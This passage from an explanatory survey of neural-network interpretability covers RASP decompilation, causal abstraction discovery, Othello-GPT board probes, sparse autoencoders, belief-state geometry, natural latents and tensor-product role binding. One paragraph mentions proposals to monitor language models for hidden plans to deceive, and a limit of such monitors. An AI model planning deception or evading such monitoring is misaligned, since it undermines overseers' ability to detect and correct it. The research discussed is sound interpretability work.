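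The five formal-language networks that generalised but could not be decompiled weaken this inference. All five were 100% accurate on the longest inputs, and layer normalisation was the obstacle to decompiling each one. One of them had learned brackets nested up to three deep. The networks for depths two, four and twelve all yielded programs, and changing "four" to "three" in the depth-four program gives a correct program for depth three. So the task has a short RASP program, although the network may perform the task in some other way.

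Another of the five networks recognised strings in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. An automaton with two states can do this, since it only has to remember whether the last such symbol was a 0. But according to theory, a closely related RASP dialect can't express the rule. The network may therefore use a short algorithm that RASP is the wrong language to describe.

The matching test was also harder to pass for networks that did not generalise, because a program had to reproduce a network's outputs at all lengths, including its errors on long inputs. Huang and colleagues tested how much this mattered on six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on short inputs but did badly on the longest ones. When the program only had to match the short inputs, three of the six could be decompiled into short programs. For the other three, replacing the divisor in layer normalisation with a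 constant still ruined almost every prediction.

A simpler explanation for two of the three algorithmic failures is that the networks had not fully learned their tasks. The network trained on binary addition was right on only 50% of short inputs, so no method could have recovered a correct addition program from it. The network trained to tell whether the number of 1s was odd or even was right on 94% of short inputs.

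In a further experiment, the researchers trained ten networks on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled, but at least three networks in each group were not in the other. Partway through training, one network correctly copied 99% of lists of 51 to 100 numbers but could not yet be decompiled. It could be decompiled once training finished, so it had probably learned most of the copying algorithm before the method could find it.

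Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program, for instance because of layer normalisation. They describe this as uncommon, but layer normalisation blocked decompilation in five of the 22 tasks on which networks generalised. Failure to decompile a network with this method is therefore weak evidence that the network has no short program.

Successfully recovering a program is much better evidence that the network has one. The translation comes directly from the network's weights, so it has far less freedom than the non-linear alignment maps that can fit almost any algorithm to a network. Some freedom remains, because the researchers fitted new constants and functions during simplification and allowed the program to differ from the network on up to 10% of inputs. The networks were also small and had one task each, so the results don't contradict the claim that decompiling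 may be intractable for larger systems. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short RASP program, but it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

### Finding causal abstractions without a hypothesis

A RASP program describes a network in terms of tokens and positions, which may not be the quantities that matter. Causal abstraction allows any high-level variables, but normally someone has to propose them. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) proved that under certain conditions an algorithm can learn these variables from measurements of the network.

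Suppose 60 units in one layer influence 60 units in a later layer only through two quantities, such as the last digit of a number and the sum of its digits. A table of which units influence which would have 3,600 entries, but the two quantities, called factors, would explain them all. If all influence passes through the factors, a model containing only the factors is a causal abstraction of the network.

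Finding the factors requires further conditions:

- The measurements include every common cause of the measured units, and the units are statistically independent only where the causal links imply it.
- Each factor depends on at least two units.
- Each factor has two kinds of "anchor": a unit that influences only that factor, and a unit that only that factor influences.
- The investigator knows how many factors there are.

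The anchors make the problem solvable because each anchor's row and column in the table show the connections of a single factor, while the rows and columns of other units may mix the connections of several factors. Under these conditions, only one set of connections between units and factors is possible, except that the factors can be in any order.

The factors' values are still ambiguous. The algorithm might return the cube of the digit sum instead of the digit sum, because the later units could undo the cubing. Anderson used the same freedom to construct rival theories of mental imagery. If each factor is a weighted sum of its units plus a constant, only its scale and zero point remain ambiguous, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

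Some of these conditions are plausible for a neural network. The anchor condition is less strict than the usual assumption that each unit belongs to only one high-level variable. The independence condition is more doubtful, because each layer's activations follow exactly from those of the previous layer, and exact dependence can create statistical independencies that the causal links do not imply.

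Saulus and colleagues first tested their method on artificial systems with known factors. The average correlation between the recovered factors and the true ones was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. In one set of these experiments, deliberately mixing up the factors still gave correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7, so 0.83 is less impressive than it appears.

They then trained five networks to decide whether numbers up to a million were divisible by 6, and searched the activations for three factors. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. On a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, the scores were 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3, compared with at most 0.14 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7. Saulus and colleagues point out that a low score might mean the network uses another strategy, perhaps one that works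 only up to a million. They could interpret the factors only by comparing them with concepts they already had in mind.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

A network may also perform a task with a large collection of rules that no short program summarises. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do simple arithmetic this way. They studied how four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

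The researchers swapped activations between prompts and found a circuit that accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, in the second half of the model were enough to get the answers right. The researchers then plotted how strongly each of these units responded to different pairs of numbers. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to simpler patterns, such as an even first number. Several units each add a little to the score of the answer 158, and together they give it the highest score.

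For each of the four arithmetic operations, 91% of the 3,200 most important units fitted at least one rule of this kind. Switching off all the units for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced accuracy less on other problems. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 units per layer chosen to match each problem reduced accuracy almost to zero. The same happened early in training, so the rules do not seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm.

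On problems the model got wrong, more of the units applied than on problems it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. Nikankin and colleagues had expected that the model might make mistakes when too few rules applied.

Some of the descriptions may be loose, because the researchers chose the types of rule themselves and counted a unit as following a rule if the overlap was more than 60%. Llama3-8B also reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes it hard to use the digit-by-digit methods children learn. Models that read digits separately might work differently.

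Even if the rules are right, they could be parts of a more compact method. For example, a result between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 must be 158, 168 or 178. If it also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 158. Networks trained on modular addition combine approximate cosets in much the same way.

Later studies found more structure of this kind in how models add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a line that tracks size, and proposed that the models add by a version of the clock algorithm. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit. Neither study shows whether a similarly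 compact method explains multiplication and division, which Nikankin and colleagues also attribute to collections of rules.

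## How can we find the categories a system uses when they may not be ours?

Automatic methods can still depend on categories people chose in advance, such as RASP's tokens and positions, but a system may use categories nobody has thought to look for. Sloman and Chrisley warned that the best description of a virtual machine may need concepts "we have never dreamed of". Suppose a chess network has a state for some pattern of pieces that usually occurs alongside threats, but no state for threats themselves. A probe for threats will partly succeed, and we won't be able to tell from its score which pattern the network represents.

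### Ontological blindness

According to *More things than are dreamt of in your biology* (Sloman and Chrisley, 2005), observers may need up to three orders of ontology. A first-order ontology covers physical things, such as a cat, a mouse and the distance between them. A second-order ontology adds perceivers of physical things, so it can include the fact that the cat has seen the mouse. A third-order ontology adds perceivers of perceivers, such as a mouse that keeps still because the cat might see it, or a person who notices their own confusion. Sloman and Chrisley argue that the second and third orders refer to the contents of virtual machines.

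An observer with only a first-order ontology could record a mouse's position a thousand times a second and still be unable to record that it was hiding. Sloman and Chrisley call this kind of failure ontological blindness, and more data of the same kind would not fix it. They conclude that cognitive science has to speculate about concepts first, as theoretical physics does.

Two familiar illusions show how much the choice of categories matters. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, and an observer needs only geometrical categories to see it flip. The duck-rabbit is a drawing that looks like either animal, and seeing it flip requires categories for animals and their parts, as Sloman (2003) points out in *What kind of virtual machine is capable of human consciousness?* A scientist who described both experiences in terms of lines and angles would miss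 what changes when the duck-rabbit flips.

A poor ontology can also lead scientists to ask the wrong question. One part of an animal's brain may use the apparent motion of a scene only to keep the animal balanced, while another uses it to guide a grasp. The question "Does the animal perceive the motion?" then has no single answer. But scientists can study a system's categories without sharing them. Sloman gives the example of a biologist who can describe in English what a dancing bee communicates to other bees, but cannot express that content in English.

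### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Research on the board game Othello clearly shows how an observer's categories can change the result. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with an arbitrary token for each of the 60 playable squares. The data included no explicit information that C4 is next to B4, that there are two colours, or that discs flip. After training, the next move the network ranked highest was legal 99.99% of the time, up from about 7% before training. Memorisation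 could not explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, did almost as well.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

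In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but classified each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these categories, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

Suppose one direction in the network's activations has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc that nobody flips will read +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is therefore black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's. A linear probe cannot compute this rule from that direction and whose turn it is, because it weights the activations the same way on every turn. A nonlinear probe can, so the nonlinearity that Li and colleagues found was probably in the translation from "mine" and "yours" to "black" and "white". *Linear Latent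 World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's. By using "mine" and "yours", a network that predicts moves for both sides can therefore use one set of rules.

Both teams also intervened on the network. Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until their probe's output showed a changed disc, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues simply added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Without intervention, the predictions contained about 2.7 errors per position, counting illegal moves and missed legal ones.

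| Probe | Categories | Lowest probe error | Errors per position after changing a disc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | not tested |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 0.12 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% | 0.10 |

The interventions are good evidence that the network uses the board, and they worked even for positions that no legal game could reach. But they could not easily show whether its categories are "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours", because on any single turn both descriptions refer to the same change. On black's turn, turning a white disc black is the same as turning "yours" into "mine". The better evidence for "mine" and "yours" is that the same simple directions work on both players' turns.

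Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a simple model could predict the board from a record of who had last played on each square and when, without working out any flips. The simple model was right about 80% of the time. Garg's linear probe for black and white scored only 74%, so its accuracy gave no evidence that Othello-GPT tracked flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the simple model and perfect accuracy. An investigator who had tried only linear probes for black and white might reasonably have concluded that Othello-GPT did not track the board.

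Nanda and colleagues found that the network also linearly represents which discs the latest move flipped, a category that an ordinary picture of the board lacks. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, the network tended to predict moves as if the disc had not flipped, and errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49 per position.

### How much of the network does the board explain?

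*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found exceptions. From about the thirtieth move, the network often identified all the legal moves correctly at a layer before probes could read the whole board. Late in a game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so simpler rules might be enough. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, so the network seems to use both methods.

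Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks with a method that does not depend on whether the observer describes the board by colour or by player. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained each network on a small set of labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that had reached the same board. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, and one that started with random weights scored 0.71. The one that had learned Othello was also worse at telling different boards apart. So a network can use the board to predict moves without using it to learn something new.

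*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on several variants of the game at once. The networks used one representation of the board across variants, and a probe from one game could change the predictions in another, even when the rules for updating the board differed. When a variant scrambled the names of the moves, a single rotation of the activations could match its board to the original. These results make it less likely that "mine" and "yours" are peculiar to one network, although every network in these studies learned from Othello games or close variants.

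### Features without a list of concepts

Nanda and colleagues had to think of the category "mine" before they could look for it. Sparse dictionary learning searches the activations for categories, so researchers don't have to think of them first. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection called the dictionary.

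*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) gives the equations for a common version. If x is a list of d activations, the autoencoder computes

- z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), which scores every direction in the dictionary, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero
- x̂ = W_dec z + b, which adds up the chosen directions in proportion to their scores.

Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constant b to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The dictionary has more directions than the layer has units, to allow for overlapping features. An older version replaces the fixed k with a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores.

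A feature here is one direction in the dictionary together with the encoder's rule for how strongly it is active. The objective depends only on accuracy and sparsity, so researchers don't have to specify any concepts in advance. In Othello-GPT, the method could in principle find a feature for "my disc on E6" even if everyone studying the network classified discs only as black or white.

Someone would still have to recognise the feature. It would be active for black discs on half the turns and white discs on the other half, which would look like noise to anyone who had not thought of the category "mine". Dictionary learning can therefore find a category that its user cannot name. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sensibly treats features as hypotheses to test with controlled experiments.

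#### Dictionary size and random seeds

The size of a dictionary can change the categories it contains. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by adding one of ten colour directions to one of ten shape directions, all at right angles and of length 1. A dictionary with 20 directions can learn the colours and shapes. It uses two features to describe a red square, each with a score of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with 100 directions can have a separate feature for every combination, and it describes a red square with a single score of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so the larger dictionary would contain 100 categories even though the network was built from 20 directions.

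Something similar happens in language models. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the features of a first one, and found that a feature for Einstein split into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Large dictionaries also contained information that smaller ones missed, so neither size gave a definitive list of features.

Even with the dictionary size fixed, the features an autoencoder learns depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random initial weights. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features had only 30% of them in common. Autoencoders that keep the k highest scores were less stable than those trained with a penalty. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide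 up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model really uses.

#### Dictionaries for random networks

The method can also be checked by applying it to a model that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared dictionaries for trained language models with dictionaries for models with random weights. It used a standard automated test, in which a language model describes a feature and the score depends on how well the description predicts when the feature is active. In many settings, the features of random models scored about as well as those of trained ones.

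This result is possible because a random network still passes on information about its input. A feature that responds to the word "bank" is easy to describe whether or not training produced it. Being easy to describe is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned, though the result does not show that the features of trained networks are meaningless.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the dictionary instead of the network. Dictionaries with random directions or random patterns of activity did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests, including one for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). Trained dictionaries explained 71% of the variation in artificial data with known features, but recovered only 9% of those features. Accurate reconstruction is therefore also weak evidence that a dictionary has found the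 right categories.

### Predicting the shape of a network's categories

Computational mechanics is a theory of prediction that the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since the late 1980s. If we know what process generated the training data, we can use the theory to work out which distinctions an ideal predictor must make, and then check whether a network makes them.

For example, suppose a source repeats three steps forever: it emits a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point cannot see which step comes next but can work out a probability for each. This set of probabilities is called a "belief state", though the term does not imply that the predictor believes anything. If the first digit is 0, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as the random digit, so the probability that the fixed 1 comes next is two thirds.

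| Digits so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The prediction is that some linear function of the network's activations will map every history to the point for its belief state. Like the Myhill–Nerode classes, these points distinguish histories by their whole future. For example, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after both 10 and 01, but the digit after that has a one-in-four chance of being 0 after 10 and is certain to be 0 after 01.

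One reason a network trained to predict one token at a time might keep such a distinction is that later positions in a transformer can use the activations of earlier ones, so information can be worth computing before it is needed. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested this idea with a "myopic" Othello network, whose training optimised the activations at each move only for the immediate prediction. Probes found the board much less clearly in this network than in an ordinary one. The myopic network also predicted moves less well, so the comparison is only suggestive.

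Adam Shai and colleagues tested the geometric prediction in 2024, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They used a source with three hidden states whose belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a small transformer to predict the source's next token, then fitted a linear map from its activations to the triangle and recovered the fractal. In a second source, some different belief states led to the same next-token prediction. The transformer still distinguished them, but the information was spread over several layers rather than concentrated in the last one.

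This success is striking because the researchers derived a complicated shape before looking for it. But fitting a linear map is a form of probing, so it doesn't show how the network uses the shape. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) went further by predicting how the weights would produce it. Attention combines earlier tokens in parallel and cannot update a belief state one token at a time. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out how this restriction should distort the geometry after the first attention layer, and found that distortion in trained networks.

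The hidden states may not be ones a person would think of. In 2025, Riechers, Elliott and Shai trained networks on data that a small quantum model could describe but that a classical hidden-state model would need far more states to reproduce. The networks' activations matched the geometry of the smaller quantum model, even though the networks ran on ordinary computers. An investigator who looked only for classical hidden states would have been looking for the wrong categories.

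Shai and colleagues reported in 2026 that when several independent sources generate the data, transformers tend to keep a separate set of directions for each source. For five sources with three states each, keeping a separate belief state for each source takes 10 dimensions in total, while a single belief state covering every combination would need 242.

All these experiments used artificial sources that the researchers already understood. Nobody has a list of the hidden states that generate English text, so the theory cannot yet predict the geometry of an ordinary language model in the same detail.

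### When can one ontology be translated into another?

Two models may make the same predictions while using different hidden variables to explain them. The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell asked when a variable in one such model must be a function of the variables in the other. Their answer, in *Natural Latents* (2025), concerns latent variables, which a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. For two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, a latent variable Λ is "natural" if it satisfies two conditions:

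- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

For example, suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 10,000 times. If we know the bias, the first 5,000 tosses don't help us predict the other 5,000. We can also estimate the bias from either half alone to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent. With only ten tosses, the margin for each half is around 44 points, which is too wide for redundancy to hold.

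The main theorem is that any variable satisfying redundancy is a function of any variable satisfying mediation. Suppose this were false, so that a mediating variable M left some redundant variable R uncertain. Learning X₁ would then reveal R, and since X₂ also reveals R, we would learn something new about X₂. But M mediates, so once we know M, we can't learn anything new about X₂ from X₁.

Two natural latents for the same observations therefore determine each other, no matter how much the two models otherwise differ. If an investigator's model has a natural latent and the network's variables mediate between the same observations, the network's variables must contain the investigator's concept. Small violations of the conditions lead to only small errors in translation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions can guarantee a translation.

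Many useful concepts do not meet these conditions. Suppose X₁ is the left half of a chessboard and X₂ is the right half. A queen on the left may threaten a king on the right, but neither half alone reveals the threat, so redundancy fails. Two chess programs might both track threats, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Sometimes no natural latent exists. Suppose one sensor records a fair coin toss and another copies the first sensor's reading correctly 90% of the time. Any variable that mediates between them must carry some information, because the readings are correlated. But every combination of readings can occur, so the only variable we can determine with certainty from either reading alone is a constant, which carries no information.

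The theorem also assumes that both models make the same predictions about all observations, not just the next one. Almost all the turns the Manhattan networks produced were legal, but the networks did not match the true map over longer routes, so the theorem would not apply to them. Even when the assumptions hold, the function that translates between the models may be as complicated as the unrestricted alignment maps that can match almost any algorithm to a network. And before using the function, an investigator has to find the network's latent variables among its activations.

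## How can we tell whether a system's representations have a syntax?

Suppose an investigator can identify the concepts in a network's activations, and finds Ann, Bob and love. The finding would be the same whether the input was "Ann loves Bob" or "Bob loves Ann". To distinguish the two sentences, the network has to represent who loves whom. Ann and Bob are called fillers, "lover" and "loved" are roles, and pairing a filler with a role is called role-filler binding. A system has at least a simple syntax if it binds fillers to roles by a general rule that lets any person fill either role.

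Some existing tools lose this information. The J-lens, introduced in 2026, gives each word in a language model's vocabulary a direction in the activations and lists the words whose directions are most active. Researchers have proposed monitoring models for hidden plans with such lists, but a list containing "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" does not show who is planning to deceive whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 12 to 27 billion weights. Given the full activations, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether someone was doing an action or receiving it. Given only the part of the activations that the lens uses, the probe did worse than it did with a random part of the same size. The models therefore represented these roles mostly outside that part, though not entirely, since erasing it damaged binding in one of the three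 models.

### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought must have a syntax. Their target was connectionism, the theory that the mind works like a neural network. The argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann.
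2. If thoughts are built from reusable parts, this is what we should expect, because the same parts and the same rule of combination produce both thoughts.
3. A connectionist network need not be systematic. It could have one unit for "Ann loves Bob" and an unrelated unit for "Bob loves Ann", and it could easily have the first without the second.
4. Reusable parts therefore explain systematicity better, so the mind is not connectionist at the level where psychology explains thought.

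Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network might implement a symbolic system, as transistors implement a chess program. *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma this creates for connectionists. A connectionist theory is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, but if it does so by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to the language of thought.

The inference in step 4 is open to question, because having parts does not guarantee systematicity either. A symbolic program can be unsystematic too, for instance if it has a rule that Bob may never come first. The main connectionist reply was to step 3, in which each thought is a single unit. A network can also represent a thought as a pattern across many units, which can be made from the patterns for Ann, Bob and love.

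### Binding by multiplication

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), gave a general method for building such patterns. Each filler has a vector f, each role has a vector r, and the whole structure is the sum of their products:

h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The tensor product, ⊗, multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid.

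For example, let Ann be (1, 2) and Bob be (3, 1), and let the lover role be (1, 1) and the loved role be (1, −1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. To encode "Ann loves Bob", we add two grids:

| | Ann ⊗ lover | Bob ⊗ loved | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First row | 1, 1 | 3, −3 | 4, −2 |
| Second row | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |

To find the lover, we add the two numbers in each row of the sum and halve the result. This gives (1, 2), which is Ann. To find the person loved, we subtract the second number from the first and halve the result. This gives (3, 1), which is Bob.

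The grid for "Bob loves Ann" has rows (4, 2) and (3, −1), and the same two calculations now give Bob as the lover and Ann as the person loved. The first column is (4, 3) for both sentences because it is the sum of the vectors for Ann and Bob, so only the second column shows who loves whom.

Decoding is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. At most two vectors can be independent if each has only two numbers, so adding a third role for the verb would require longer vectors.

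A network could also stretch and rotate the grid until no single activation had anything obvious to do with Ann. Even then, if we take the vector for "Ann loves Bob", subtract the one for "Ann loves Carl" and add the one for "Dan loves Carl", we should get the vector for "Dan loves Bob". An investigator can check whether a network's activations behave this way.

It is debatable whether this meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for parts. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* explains that complex mental symbols are usually thought to contain other symbols as literal parts, as a written sentence contains words. After the addition, the representation of Ann is not a separate piece of the grid, although a simple calculation recovers it. For detection, it matters more whether the network's later layers do something equivalent to that calculation.

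### Marks of a language of thought

In *The best game in town* (2022), Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum argue that much of human and animal thought has a language-like format, and they list six properties of such a format. The table shows how each property might appear in behaviour and what an investigator would still have to find inside the system.

| Property | Sign in behaviour | What inspection has to find |
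| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrete constituents | Changing one part of a thought leaves the rest intact | Separable states for the parts |
| Role-filler independence | A new name works at once in either role | The same state for Ann as lover and as loved |
| Predicate–argument structure | Correct answers about who did what to whom | A state for the relation, linked to its participants |
| Logical operators | Correct use of "not" and "or" with unfamiliar material | A reusable state for "not" |
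| Inferential promiscuity | A fact learned in one task helps in many others | One stored state that all those tasks use |
| Abstract content | The same response to Ann's name and to her picture | A state without details of the word or the picture |

Behaviour can provide good evidence for the last three properties, because they concern what a system can do with a thought. The first two are claims about format, and as Anderson argued about mental images, a different format can produce the same responses if the process that uses it compensates for the difference. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues rely on experiments from several branches of psychology, but critics have interpreted the results differently. *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* accepts that some behaviour is compatible with a language of thought but considers the theory a poor way to understand human cognition.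 In a neural network, investigators can at least look for the states in the right-hand column.

### Fitting tensor products to networks

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) tested whether the vectors in recurrent networks fit Smolensky's equation. They trained the networks to compress a list of up to six digits into a single vector and then reproduce the list from that vector. For each guess about what the roles might be, they fitted tensor products to the vectors and gave these to the half of the network that writes out the list. The network reproduced more than 99% of the lists correctly when each digit's role was its position counted from both ends, 87% when it was the position counted from the left, and 11% when it was the position counted from the right.

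The results for English were much weaker. In four networks that encoded sentences, a scheme that gave every word the same role usually did about as well as any other. These networks seemed to keep a list of words with incomplete information about structure.

The result is different for recent language models. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) studied seven of them, starting with the activations for the full stop at the end of a sentence. The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct the sentence from these activations, then gave it tensor products instead. When the tensor products used the roles subject, verb and object, the decoder reconstructed every simple sentence perfectly.

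This did not show that the language models used the structure, because the researchers had trained the decoder themselves. They therefore replaced the activations of one model, GPT-OSS-20b, for the variable parts of its input. With suitable roles, the model's behaviour stayed largely the same on tasks that included arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of code, and turning sentences into the passive. When the researchers edited the structure to move "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The fitted equation also worked for combinations absent from the fitting data, such as "scientist" as a subject.

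The analyst still chooses the roles, so some of the structure might come from the analyst. Two results make this less likely. In networks that manipulated lists of letters, a scheme based on each letter's neighbours had 729 roles but fit worse than one with 21, so having more roles was not enough for a good fit. When the task was to sort the letters, which makes their original order irrelevant, a scheme with no positions fit well.

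But a good fit does not show that the network uses exactly those roles. A network that encodes positions only from the left will also fit a scheme that counts from both ends, because that scheme includes positions from the left. For sentences with varied grammar, roles based on word order fitted the representations at the full stops much better than roles based on grammatical position. This is good evidence that the models bind words to positions in a sequence, but weaker evidence that they build anything like a grammatical tree.

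### Probes for parse trees

A parse tree represents a sentence's grammar by linking each word to the word it depends on. To look for such a tree in a network, researchers can train a probe that transforms the activations so that the distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the tree. In "Ann loves Bob", both names are one link from the verb and two links from each other, and the same is true in "Bob loves Ann". So even a perfect probe of this kind could recover the shape of the tree without showing that the network represents who loves whom.

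A probe may also learn the grammar itself instead of finding it in the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed comparing each probe with one trained on a control task. For a probe that labels parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The network has no reason to contain these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Barez and colleagues give the formula:

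selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels would have a selectivity of only 2 points, so its high accuracy would be weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural-network probes with similar accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words, which would be a poor way to analyse grammar. High selectivity also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe extracts.

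Interventions on a system's internal activations can test whether its representations have a syntax. In "What did Ann buy?", the word "what" stands for the thing bought, although it comes at the other end of the sentence from "buy". *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes earlier work that applied distributed alignment search, which swaps part of a model's activations between sentences, to Pythia-6.9B and found evidence of one shared representation for seven constructions of this kind. The swaps worked better when the two sentences were both about living things or both about objects, so the representation was not purely grammatical.

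### Tags that link names to facts

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how language models keep track of facts in a prompt. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model gives Alice and France one tag, gives Bob and Thailand another, and answers by retrieving the country with the same tag as Bob.

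They also proposed that each tag is a vector that the model adds to the activations for a word. Addition would not work if the model summed everything into one vector, because Alice + tag 1 + Bob + tag 2 equals Alice + tag 2 + Bob + tag 1. A transformer avoids this problem by keeping separate activations for each word.

To test the idea in LLaMA-30b, they estimated the difference between the two tags from 500 samples. They then added it to one word's activations and subtracted it from the other's, which should swap the tags. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that matched the text.

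| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one pair of tags reversed the answers, and swapping both restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags were not specific to countries. In a version with three people, tags from the same task gave 88% accuracy, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and tags from a task with longer descriptions gave only 47%. Chance was 33%. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every large enough model of two families, and it was more reliable in larger models. They also found a question-answering task on which the model bound facts in a different way.

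### Pointers and addresses

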